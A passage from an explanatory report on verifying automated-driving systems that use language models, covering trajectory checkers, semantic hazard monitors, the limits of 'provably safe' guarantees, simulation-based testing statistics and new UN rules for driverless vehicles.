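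A small classifier reads the model's internal activity just before the model gives its yes-or-no answer and estimates the probability of a collision. The monitor uses this estimate instead of the answer, and compares it with a threshold based on past examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the current scene. Without the classifier, the monitor based on Qwen raised the alarm for 95.6% of safe paths.

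The full monitor worked similarly with a second model, Nvidia's Cosmos. It flagged 88.4% of the paths that led to a collision, compared with 39.1% for the model's own answers. The monitor also flagged 44.5% of the safe paths.

A monitor with this many false alarms could not control a car by itself. The test set contained 2,489 frames with unsafe paths and 12,832 with safe ones, so about three quarters of the Qwen monitor's alarms were false. Unsafe paths are much rarer in ordinary driving, so almost every alarm there would be false. The monitor might be more useful for triggering a second check or a slight slowdown. It also covers only the area in front of the car, and its developers have tested it only in simulation.

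### Rules that adjust the planner

*μDrive* enforces rules earlier, by changing the settings of a conventional planner. A passenger or engineer writes short rules in a special programming language. Each rule has an event that triggers it, optional conditions, one or more actions, and usually an event that ends it.

In one example, the trigger is detecting another vehicle and the condition is that it is night. The car then dips its headlights and lowers its maximum speed by 5 km/h until it no longer detects the vehicle. The software sends these settings to Apollo's planner, which computes the path as usual.

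Such rules helped Apollo give way in the tests described earlier, but the software does not check the resulting path, so it cannot guarantee that the car fulfils the rule's purpose. The language was designed for passengers' preferences as well as traffic law, and a badly written rule can make the car less cautious.

In an example from the paper, drivers on a motorway in Madeira may exceed the usual limit by 10 km/h in good weather. The rule checks for rain, fog and snow only when the car enters the motorway and, if there is none, raises the maximum speed until the car leaves. If rain starts in between, the rule does not lower the maximum again. A temporal-logic formula that required good weather at every step would avoid this mistake.

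### What companies have disclosed

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a checker on public roads. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described it as a "separate, AI-based safety system" on board the car. The checker tests every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that violate a limit or risk a collision. Waymo says the checker uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards.

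Waymo uses its vision-language model only for hints about unusual scenes. For example, the model can interpret a police officer's hand signals or suggest another route when a vehicle ahead is on fire. Waymo doesn't let it drive the car because the company considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space.

It is unclear how independent the validation layer is of the model it checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes one large model that predicts other road users' behaviour, generates the car's paths and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, a single error could affect both the path and the check. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, it might plan a path across the cyclist's route and also give the validation layer information that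 makes the path look clear. Separate sensor processing or fixed physical limits could catch this, but Waymo does not explain how the layer combines its inputs.

Neither post states the layer's rules, its assumptions about other drivers or how often it rejects a path. An outside group therefore could not reproduce the check from these descriptions, although it could reproduce RSS or SanDRA from theirs. The company's safety record covers the whole system, so it cannot show how much the layer contributes.

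Mobileye keeps its language model out of the safety loop, so a wrong answer from the model should not affect the distance checks. Nvidia runs a safety stack of conventional driving software beside its learned one. Both designs resemble the Supervisor by Stahl and colleagues. How much protection they offer depends on details such as whether the two parts share perception software and which one prevails when they disagree.

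## What "provable safety" covers and what it leaves out

Lin and colleagues describe SanDRA's driving actions as "provably safe". A proof of this kind is conditional. For a checker backed by a verified fallback, it runs as follows. If

1. the perception software reports every relevant road user, with errors no larger than assumed,
2. the car can brake and steer as the vehicle model assumes,
3. other road users stay within the assumed limits on their behaviour,
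4. the formulas express the traffic rules correctly,
5. the software computes the right result on time, and
6. the car starts with a valid fallback,

then the ego vehicle does not cause a collision.

None of these conditions requires the language model to be right, provided that the checker takes no information from it. The model can report a car that isn't there, misjudge a distance or propose nonsense, and the conclusion still follows. In the design by Jain and colleagues, however, the model reports the colour of the traffic light, so the first condition does depend on the model.

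The proof shows that the car can cause a collision only if one of the six conditions fails. The probability of causing a collision in an hour of driving is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each condition fails in that hour. If each failed once in 10,000 hours, the limit would be 6 in 10,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Most failures of a condition would harm nobody, so the true risk is lower than the sum, but the proof does not establish how much lower.

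The first five conditions can fail at any time. The sixth fails if the software takes over in a situation that is already critical, as it did in many of SanDRA's simulated drives.

### A pedestrian the sensors miss

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing steps off the kerb and the perception software does not detect them. The prediction then contains no region for this person, so the checker can approve a path through where they are standing.

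Error margins, the usual answer to imperfect sensors, do not protect a pedestrian the sensors fail to detect. Enlarging the region around a detected pedestrian by half a metre covers a position error of up to that distance, but an undetected pedestrian has no region to enlarge. Phantom road users do not help either, because the software places them only at the edge of the visible area.

Safety margins are not an absolute guarantee, even for objects the car has detected. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how uncertainty affects RSS, Mobileye's distance-based model. Intel funded the work and employed one of the three. They point out that any series of measurements could, by chance, be wildly wrong. More measurements lower that chance, but a car that must react within a fraction of a second may not have time to collect enough.

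Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose sensing with at least two independent subsystems, each able to detect any object. Suppose each subsystem misses something dangerous once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both subsystems fail in the same hour is about 1 in 900 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to measure each subsystem's error rate, instead of the billion hours needed to measure the combined rate directly.

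The weak point is the assumption that the subsystems fail independently. Heavy snow can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. If one failure in a hundred affects both subsystems, the combined failure rate rises to 1 in 3 million, about 300 times higher than if failures were independent.

### A road with less grip than assumed

The second condition is easy to break because braking depends on the road as well as the car. The tyres can supply a force of at most μ times the force pressing the car onto the road, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a downhill slope, the pressing force is smaller and gravity pulls the car forward. The strongest possible braking is therefore

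g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

where θ is the angle of the slope and g is 9.8 m/s². With μ = 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, this gives 7.8 m/s² on a flat road and 6.8 m/s² on a 10% descent. With μ = 0.1, a plausible value for ice, it gives 1.0 m/s² on the flat and nothing at all on the descent, where the car cannot stop. Bends reduce braking further, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car.

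Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap that RSS requires under different conditions. In the table, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the leader can brake at up to 1 g. The ego vehicle takes half a second to respond and may accelerate at 0.3 g during that time.

| Braking the ego vehicle can rely on | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.5 g | 52.4 m |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
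| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m |

A car that always left a gap of almost 700 metres would be safe in all these conditions, but nobody would want to use it on a dry summer day. If it instead always assumed braking at 0.6 g, it would drive normally, but its safety proof would not apply on ice, where it can't brake that hard.

Lin and colleagues used a fixed braking limit of 6 m/s², about 0.6 g, in their experiments. SanDRA's scene description includes the weather, so the language model's input may show that the road is icy, but this does not change the checker's braking limit. The checker would calculate that a car travelling at 7.7 m/s, the speed in the Göppingen example, could stop within 5 metres, although on flat ice it would need about 30 metres.

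To avoid choosing one value for all roads, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's *operational design domain*, the range of conditions it is designed for, into many small pieces. One piece might cover flat, dry motorways and another icy hills. Engineers would prove the safe distance for each piece using its worst-case values, and the car would switch between pieces as conditions changed. The proof would hold within each piece, but it would be uncertain whether the car had picked the right one.

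The car could use general knowledge to make this choice. For example, it could switch to the icy piece before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it had not detected any ice. It could also brake lightly from time to time to measure how well the brakes work. Koopman and colleagues prefer this approach to putting probabilities into the distance formula, which would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also reject "worst-case" values that are only usually true, because these hide the problem.

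The paper leaves the mathematics of switching for future work, so it is unclear how often a car would choose wrongly. Conditions can also change during an emergency stop. In one of the paper's examples, the car in front brakes hard in cleared wheel tracks while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

Engineers can test a vehicle model by recording real drives and checking whether every recorded movement lies within the model's limits. This reveals limits that are too narrow, but only for the conditions in the recordings, so summer drives can't be used to check the limits for ice.

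The same difficulty affects proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier would prove that an AI system meets a specification according to a mathematical model of the world. Critics doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough model for most uses, and evidence from driving supports their concern. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023) lists modelling errors and simplifications among the main obstacles to validating automated vehicles. Even in the simple case of one car following another, where the physics is well understood, the required gap in the table varies by a factor of 17 depending on the grip.

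### Road users who exceed the limits

A lead vehicle that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than its brakes could stop it. Allowing for an instant stop would increase the gap in the first row of the table from 40.5 to 72.4 metres. Koopman and colleagues also mention vehicles sliding backwards on icy hills, which violates the assumption that the lead vehicle never moves backwards.

The usual solution is to monitor the assumptions while driving. For example, the prediction software SPOT enlarges the region it expects a road user could occupy once that road user has broken an assumed limit. This helps only if the violation is detected in time. If a boulder stops the car ahead instantly, it may already be too late to brake.

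Some dangerous behaviour is possible almost everywhere but rare, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. Koopman and colleagues note that traffic would be permanently gridlocked if cars assumed that every parked vehicle hid a child about to run out. They suggest that the car adjust its caution to the evidence, since the risk is low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and very high when a ball rolls into the street. If the evidence did not justify slowing enough to stop for a child, the car would not slow down that much, and the proof would not cover a child who ran out.

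### Mistakes in the rules and the mathematics

A formula can differ from the law it is supposed to express, as described earlier. The formula's mathematics can also leave out a case, as Koopman and colleagues found in the original RSS distance formula, which, like the German one, compares only stopping points.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle holds its speed for a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader brakes at only 4 m/s². The ego vehicle stops in 35 metres and the leader in 50, so the formula requires no gap. But the leader starts braking first, so during the response time the gap shrinks by half a metre and the ego vehicle ends up 2 m/s faster than the leader. The gap shrinks by another half metre before their speeds match. If the cars start less than a metre apart, they collide, even though their calculated stopping points are 15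 metres apart.

The original analysis did not cover such cases. Koopman and colleagues found them by modelling the manoeuvre with separate software, and added a second formula to handle them. The error is small, and the usual assumption that the leader can brake harder rules it out. Still, their finding is a good reason to have outsiders test a proof even when every line of it is correct.

### Late or faulty software

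Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish *functional safety*, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from *nominal safety*, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. RSS covers only nominal safety. A car needs both, because correct rules don't protect anyone if the computer running them fails. For functional safety, they rely on ISO 26262, which sets targets for hardware failure rates and procedures for developing and testing software.

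A correct result can also arrive too late. At 25 m/s, a car travels 5 metres during an unexpected delay of 0.2 seconds. SanDRA's verification is fast on average, but an average does not set an upper limit. A guarantee requires either a maximum verification time that the software never exceeds or a timer that starts the fallback when time runs out.

Delays can make it harder to decide who caused a crash. RSS assigns responsibility based on what each driver did after the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds delays to this model and finds that the situation can become dangerous at different moments for the two cars involved. It is also not obvious that every accident has such a moment. The paper's theorem that a car following the policy is never responsible for an accident therefore needs a more careful definition of responsibility than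 the original RSS one.

### Outside the guarantee

Even if every condition holds, other road users can still hit the ego vehicle. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, the available guarantee is that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds. A verified fallback extends this to the whole drive, but the guarantee still covers only collisions that the ego vehicle would cause.

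The guarantee also does not cover progress or comfort, which engineers have to measure separately.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the car does what its passengers want. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that RSS, control barrier functions and similar methods work with physical quantities such as distance and speed. They are not designed to detect that a driving model has misunderstood a direction or described something that is not there. If the model turns left when the route goes right, a checker can correctly approve the turn as safe and lawful.

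The more dangerous gap is the lack of predicates for some hazards. SanDRA's checker treats a burning car at the roadside as just a stationary obstacle, so it would approve a path that passed within half a metre of the flames without touching the car. Similarly, if an officer signals traffic to stop at a green light, a checker without a predicate for the officer's signal would let the ego vehicle drive on as long as it did not hit anyone.

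The language model might recognize both hazards because it has broader knowledge, but in these cases safety does depend on the model being right. The checker can prevent a collision when the model proposes a bad action, but it cannot supply the knowledge that a fire is dangerous.

### Monitors for unusual scenes

Engineers could add a predicate for each hazard, such as "vehicle on fire", but they cannot list every hazard in advance. Several studies from 2026 instead test *semantic monitors*, which use a trained model to judge whether something about the scene as a whole is wrong.

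In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's vision-language model Cosmos-Reason1-7B as a monitor that would run alongside the driving software. Once or twice a second, it would classify the last five seconds of video as "Normal" or "Anomaly", and hand control to a fail-safe system if it found an anomaly. The researchers want it to catch things that ordinary detectors misread, such as traffic lights carried on a lorry.

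The researchers tested the system on practice clips for the hazard perception part of the British driving test. It detected 51 of 66 hazards (77.3%) but also raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal cases, so only 37.8% of its alarms were correct. The researchers had set targets of at least 90% of hazards detected and at least 80% of alarms correct.

Runwal and colleagues state that the system meets the second target, but they base this on a separate test with still photographs of roads, in which 82.8% of alarms were correct. Since 79% of those photographs showed road damage, random alarms would have been correct almost as often. The photograph test also used a compressed version of the model that detected only 10.6% of the hazards in the video test, and the researchers rule out using that version on video. No version met either target on video, and the researchers conclude that the monitor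 must not be the only safety layer.

The video test also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure for a monitor. The compressed version had the highest accuracy, 68.7%, because it output "Normal" most of the time and most cases were normal.

Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tried a faster method using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Their software compares each video frame with phrases such as "a driving hazard on the road" and "normal driving scene". It reports a hazard if the frame matches both the general hazard description and at least one of seven specific types, such as an animal or a construction zone.

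This monitor raised the alarm at some point in 92% of about 200 videos containing hazards, and in 30% of normal videos. Requiring only one match increased the detection rate to between 96% and 99%, and the false-alarm rate to 66%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on hazard videos from the same collection. An alarm also counted as a success even if it came before or after the hazard.

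The monitor's results varied greatly by type of hazard. It did best with poor visibility, which affects most of the image, and worst with emergency scenes, where its alarms overlapped with only about 4% of the relevant period. Greer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because CLIP examines one frame at a time and cannot tell a flashing light from one that is off. The results also depended on wording. For construction zones, changing "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" to "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" cut the overall score by almost half.

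A monitor can also make driving worse. Li and colleagues tested one meant to intervene when a driving model's steering conflicted with its route at junctions. It detected no conflicts on their 16 simulated routes, but it also limited the model's control commands. These limits cut short some evasive manoeuvres and lowered the driving score when the researchers gave the model more detailed scene descriptions.

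Engineers can limit this kind of harm by letting the monitor reject proposals or request the verified fallback, but never approve anything the checker has rejected or change a command after the check. The conditional guarantee then still holds, and a false alarm makes the trip slower and less comfortable. At false-alarm rates this high, though, the delays and discomfort would be too great for ordinary driving.

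### The dispute over the word "provable"

Supporters of formal checking see its explicit assumptions as its main strength. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if an automated vehicle kills someone, people need to know why. When the assumptions are listed, investigators can work out which one failed, and regulators can dispute a value, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, before anyone is hurt. A driving model trained on recorded traffic also depends on assumptions, such as that future traffic will resemble its training data, but nobody can list them all.

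One objection to the term "provably safe" is that the public will hear it as a promise that the car will not crash. People summarizing the research can easily drop the conditions on the guarantee. Lin and colleagues explain in the body of their paper that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately they predict other road users, but in the abstract they promise "provably safe" actions without this qualification. The title of the 2020 paper by Pek and colleagues refers only to preventing autonomous vehicles from *causing* accidents, but the university titled its press release *The accident preventers*, which omits that limit.

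Koopman and colleagues argue that a more basic problem is uncertainty about sensors and the environment, which makes it hard to prove anything about a real vehicle. The proof applies only to a mathematical model of the car and the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn that inflated promises could set the field back years.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how to describe it. "Does not cause a collision under the stated assumptions" is accurate, but people can easily leave out the assumptions when they repeat it. A *safety case* is one way to keep them with the claim. It is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and to the conditions under which it applies. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, wrote one for the driving model SimLingo. Its main claim is that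 SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, under conditions that include running in the CARLA simulator, using a camera as its sensor and meeting road users who behave randomly. The first of these conditions would not hold if someone applied the argument to a real car.

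## How formal checking compares with testing in simulation

Most of the evidence in a safety case for an automated car comes from tests. Exhaustive testing on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous, as *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) points out, so engineers do much of their testing in simulation. Software picks a scenario, runs the whole driving system through it, records whether anything went wrong, and repeats with other scenarios. The result is a count, such as two collisions in 30 runs.

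A simulation run tests one course of events, whereas a formal check covers every course of events that its model allows. If a car ahead could start braking at any of 8 time steps and with any of 10 intensities, there would be 80 possibilities for one car and 512,000 for three. Simulation would need a separate run for each, while set-based prediction covers them all, and every intensity in between, in a single computation.

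A formal check covers only one decision over a few seconds. It can't show whether a hundred approved decisions in a row result in sensible driving, or whether the car reaches its destination. A simulation run includes all of those decisions and what happens between them.

### What 30 runs without a collision prove

In SanDRA's closed-loop test, both versions with set-based prediction completed all 30 runs in each setting without a collision. Their true collision rate could still be well above zero. If each run independently ends in a collision with probability p, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

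p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes 30 simulated runs without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on its crash rate is 9.5%. A system that crashed in 9.5% of runs would still pass this test one time in twenty. For larger tests of n runs, the limit is about 3/n.

The 30 runs were not fully independent, because Lin and colleagues ran each of ten starting situations three times. GPT-4o may answer differently on each repeat, but a start with plenty of room is probably easy every time. Counting only the ten starting situations raises the upper limit to 26%. Pooling all three settings gives 90 runs and an upper limit of at least 3.3%, since the settings also shared the same ten random seeds.

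Each run lasted six seconds, so a collision rate of 9.5% would mean 57 collisions per hour of driving. SanDRA is very unlikely to collide that often, but the test is too short to rule it out by counting collisions alone. The table shows how many runs stricter limits would require. The waiting times are based on 30 queries per run, made one after another, at GPT-4o's average of 5.56 seconds each.

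| Upper limit on the collision rate per run | Runs needed, all without a collision | Time spent waiting for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 14 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5.8 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 58 days |

Running simulations in parallel would shorten the wait, but even the last row would show only that the car crashes less than once in about 17 hours of driving.

Small tests are much better at comparing two systems. In setting 2, DiLu crashed in 14 of its 30 runs and SanDRA with set-based prediction crashed in none. If the two were equally safe and the runs independent, the chance that all 14 crashes would be DiLu's would be below 1 in 100,000. In setting 1, DiLu crashed only twice, and the same calculation gives about 25%, so luck could easily explain that difference.

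### Hundreds of millions of miles

Tests on real roads have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are reliable. The benchmark for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This matches the approximation above, 3 divided by the death rate.

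A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. One death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that testing can take hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what it has to demonstrate. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

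Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. RAND testimony gives a rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles for 2015, so about 3.8 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. SanDRA's simulated car, with set-based prediction and no traffic rules, covered about 5.4 miles across all 90 runs.

### Searching for failures

Most random scenarios are uneventful. If a car fails in one scenario out of 10,000, a thousand random runs have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. *Scenario-based testing* therefore concentrates on representative and dangerous situations instead of only adding up miles, as *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) explains. A scenario may start as a phrase, such as "another car cuts in". Engineers then narrow it to ranges of speeds and gaps,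 and finally to exact values that a simulator can run.

*Falsification* is a directed search for simulation settings that make the car fail. After each run, the software calculates the robustness of a safety formula, which is the margin by which the car satisfied it. Suppose the margin is 4 metres when another car cuts in 15 metres ahead, and 1.5 metres when it cuts in 12 metres ahead. The search might then try 10 metres. If the margin becomes negative, the car has violated the formula, and engineers can replay that run to investigate the failure.

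A search that finds no failure in simulation does not prove that none exists. Engineers also cannot calculate a collision rate from the failures it does find, because those scenarios were selected for being difficult.

Some of these failures may also be unavoidable. If another vehicle swerves into the car from half a metre away, no planner could prevent the crash. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that first search for a collision and then for a way the car could have avoided it. Other methods use reachability analysis to move the surrounding traffic so that the car has less room. The reachability analysis that SanDRA uses to approve decisions can therefore also produce tests that are hard for any planner, not just the one under test.

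### Making rare events common

*Rare-event sampling* makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this when estimating how often crashes would happen on the road. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 encounters on the road, and the simulator makes it happen in half of them. Each resulting crash then counts with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs produce 50 such crashes, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 crash in 100,000 encounters. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 runs to produce one such crash.

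Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated traffic to create such situations. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, they removed from the training data the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light. This helps because collisions are rare, so the software would otherwise receive very little feedback.

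IoT World Today's *Bad Driving Used to Test Driverless Cars* reports the Michigan team's estimate that its method can cut the mileage needed for safety testing by 99.9%. Applied in full to RAND's 275 million miles, that reduction would leave 275,000. But the correction depends on knowing how often the dangerous events happen on real roads. If drivers cut in twice as often as the engineers assume, the true rate of crashes from cut-ins is twice the estimate.

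### Test scenarios written in temporal logic

Temporal logic can specify a dangerous scenario as well as a rule for avoiding one. In the system by Zeng and colleagues, a language model turns a description, such as a cut-in at a short gap, into a formula in signal temporal logic. Each part of the formula names the vehicle it may change. A program checks the draft for errors and returns any it finds to the model to fix.

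The software then edits an existing traffic scene in two steps. It first changes the attacking vehicle's path without letting the ego vehicle react. It then keeps the attacker's new path unchanged and computes the ego vehicle's response, which cannot start before the attack does. An automatic monitor accepts the scene only if it satisfies the formula.

Adjusting the vehicles one after the other matters because earlier methods adjusted both together, so the ego vehicle's safety goal could push the attacker away and cancel the attack. In one comparison, the attacker instead chased the responding ego vehicle, cut in and braked to a standstill. An ego vehicle that had not reacted would have hit it. The monitor rejected that scene because the specification required a dangerous gap, not a collision.

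The share of valid scenes was 14 percentage points higher with one set of parameters for all scenario types than with a conventional method tuned separately for each type. Written descriptions produced at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent. Trained planners failed more often in the edited scenes than in the originals. Further training on the edited scenes lowered one planner's failure rate in critical situations.

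The size of that improvement depended on the following distance that the formula required the ego vehicle to keep in its response. If that distance were poorly chosen, the planner would therefore learn the wrong one. The system also uses only vehicles' paths, so it does not test whether a car's sensors would detect the attacker in time.

### From the simulator to the test track

A simulated failure is useful only if something similar can happen to a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examined this by repeating simulated tests with a real automated vehicle. The researchers described each scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which values such as a starting position can follow a probability distribution. They used a tool called VerifAI to search these scenarios for violations of the safety requirements. They then staged selected cases on a test track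 and compared the recorded movements with the simulated ones.

Roughly six in ten of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of the safe ones remained safe. The simulator was therefore a good way to choose which tests to run on the track, but its result for a single test was not reliable.

A simulated failure that does not recur on the track uses up some of the engineers' track time, although it may still point to a real weakness. A test that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track is more worrying, because engineers who relied on the simulator would never have known about the danger.

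### What Waymo uses simulation for

Waymo says it has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but the company drove them while running its service and over several versions of its software. In December 2025, it reported less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have.

Waymo also uses simulation on a far larger scale. Its automated evaluation system, the Critic, examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. The company considers simulation essential for events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three motorway lanes. It found that replaying recorded traffic was not enough, because the recorded vehicles do not respond when the automated car brakes or swerves.

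Its simulator can also generate camera images and laser-scanner data, with the weather and time of day set by a text prompt. Tests that use this data can include perception, unlike tests in simulators that supply exact positions.

Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation, or of driving with a human on board, can replace driving in which the software is fully responsible. Real traffic produces situations that nobody thought to simulate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since newer competitors have far fewer driverless miles, and adds that Waymo's experience gives the argument weight without settling the debate.

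Waymo derives its driving software, simulator and Critic from the same underlying model, so simulation could miss a mistake they share, and so could the onboard validation layer. Road data can reveal such a mistake, which supports Waymo's point about real driving.

### Why obedient simulated drivers prove little

A checker's assumptions can escape testing in a similar way. In SanDRA's closed-loop test, the other vehicles followed the *intelligent driver model*, a standard formula for how a driver adjusts speed:

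acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver wants, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* is the gap the driver wants, and the constant *a* is the maximum acceleration. With an open road ahead, the last term disappears, so a vehicle at or below its desired speed never brakes. A vehicle behind the ego vehicle slows down as the gap shrinks.

The simulated drivers follow a formula, so they never stop without a reason, look at a phone or deliberately drive into the car ahead. The formal check relies on the assumption that other vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 12 m/s², and the simulated drivers are unlikely to come near that limit in ordinary traffic. More runs with the same drivers would therefore not show whether the limit is suitable for real traffic. The simulator also provides every vehicle's exact position, so the test could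 not show what happens when perception fails.

If the simulated drivers obey every assumption and the proof is correct, a correct checker with a verified fallback cannot cause a collision. A simulation without collisions therefore shows mainly that the software has no obvious bugs. SanDRA's simulations provided somewhat more evidence, because they were the only test of the parts that the proof did not cover, such as its unverified fallback.

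To test an assumption, engineers have to break it on purpose. They can make the car ahead stop as if it had hit a wall, remove a pedestrian from the list of detected objects, or lower the road's grip without updating the value the checker uses. The simulation then shows how often each failure leads to a crash.

### Strengths and costs

The table compares simulation of the whole driving system with a formal check of each decision.

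| | Testing in simulation | Formal checking |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One course of events per run, but many decisions in a row | Every course of events within the stated limits, but one decision at a time |
| Assumptions | Simulated traffic, roads and sensors resemble real ones | Road users, the car and the perception software stay within the stated limits |
| Sensing errors | Included if the simulator generates realistic sensor data | Covered only up to the assumed error margins |
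| Progress and comfort | Measured directly | Outside the guarantee |
| Cost | Many runs before release, and more after each update | Expert work to write and verify the checker, then computing time in the car |

Formal checking and simulation both depend on a model of traffic, but errors in the model affect them differently. A formal checker assumes limits on how other road users behave, and its guarantee does not hold when someone exceeds them. Engineers can look for such cases in recorded traffic. If a simulator is unrealistic, its collision count will be wrong, and engineers may not know by how much or in which direction.

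Simulation is clearly better than formal checking for measuring progress and comfort. Lin and colleagues discovered SanDRA's high fallback rate and unnecessary braking by running it in a simulator.

Simulation needs a lot of computing before release but adds no time on the road, while a formal check adds a little time to every decision the car makes.

### When the language model is updated

Simulation results apply to the version that the engineers tested. A new language model may drive better on average and still fail in a situation that the old one handled well, so the old count of collisions is weak evidence about the new system. Waymo tests each improved version of its driving software in simulation before releasing it. A developer who relies on statistical limits like those in the first table needs thousands of new runs for every update.

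The checker's guarantee carries over without a new proof, as long as the checker takes no information from the language model.

Engineers still have to repeat some measurements when they change the model. The checker could reject more of the new model's proposals, so the car would use the fallback more often and slow down. The new model could also change how often the guarantee's conditions hold. For example, if it tends to leave smaller gaps and change lanes more often, each manoeuvre still has to pass the check, but the car may spend more time in places where another driver's sudden mistake leads to a crash.

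A change to the car can require a change to the checker, even if the language model stays the same. For example, if new tyres reduce the car's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², engineers have to update the checker's limit and repeat the relevant simulations.

### Using simulation to test the checker

Simulation and formal checking work well together because the proof narrows down the possible causes of a crash. If the simulated car causes a collision, either one of the proof's assumptions failed or the checker has a bug. The simulator tracks the true position and speed of every vehicle, so software can automatically record any broken assumption. If the car causes a collision while every assumption holds, that is direct evidence of a bug in the checker.

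This also reduces the amount of testing. Simulation can tighten the earlier limit on the risk, which counted every failed condition as a collision. The new limit is the sum, over all the conditions, of

P(condition fails) × P(collision if it fails)

Suppose that once in every 10,000 hours of driving, the road has less grip than the checker assumes, and that the car crashes in 2% of these cases. This would cause 2 crashes per million hours. Showing directly that the rate is no higher than this would take about 1.5 million hours without such a crash.

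Engineers could instead measure the two parts separately. About 30,000 hours of road data without a loss of grip would support the first figure at 95% confidence, and 149 simulated runs on a slippery road without a collision would support the second. Each figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined result is at least 90%. The calculation requires the simulator to reproduce slippery roads accurately, which engineers would have to confirm on a track.

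A mistake in the checker's formula can go undetected even in simulation if the test uses the same formula to decide whether the car broke a rule. For example, if the formula sets a safe distance that is too short, the simulated car would keep that distance and the test would record that it complied. Measuring collisions separately, or having another team write the test's formulas, makes this less likely.

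### What regulators ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to demonstrate a robust design and compliance with traffic rules. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. Virtual testing tools must also meet credibility criteria, so manufacturers have to show that a simulator's results are trustworthy before relying on them.

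The rules also require an audited safety management system, a data recorder in the vehicle and continuous monitoring after release. They rely more on these processes and on a safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a guidance document on judging the credibility of simulations. The document was due to go to the responsible working party in September 2026.

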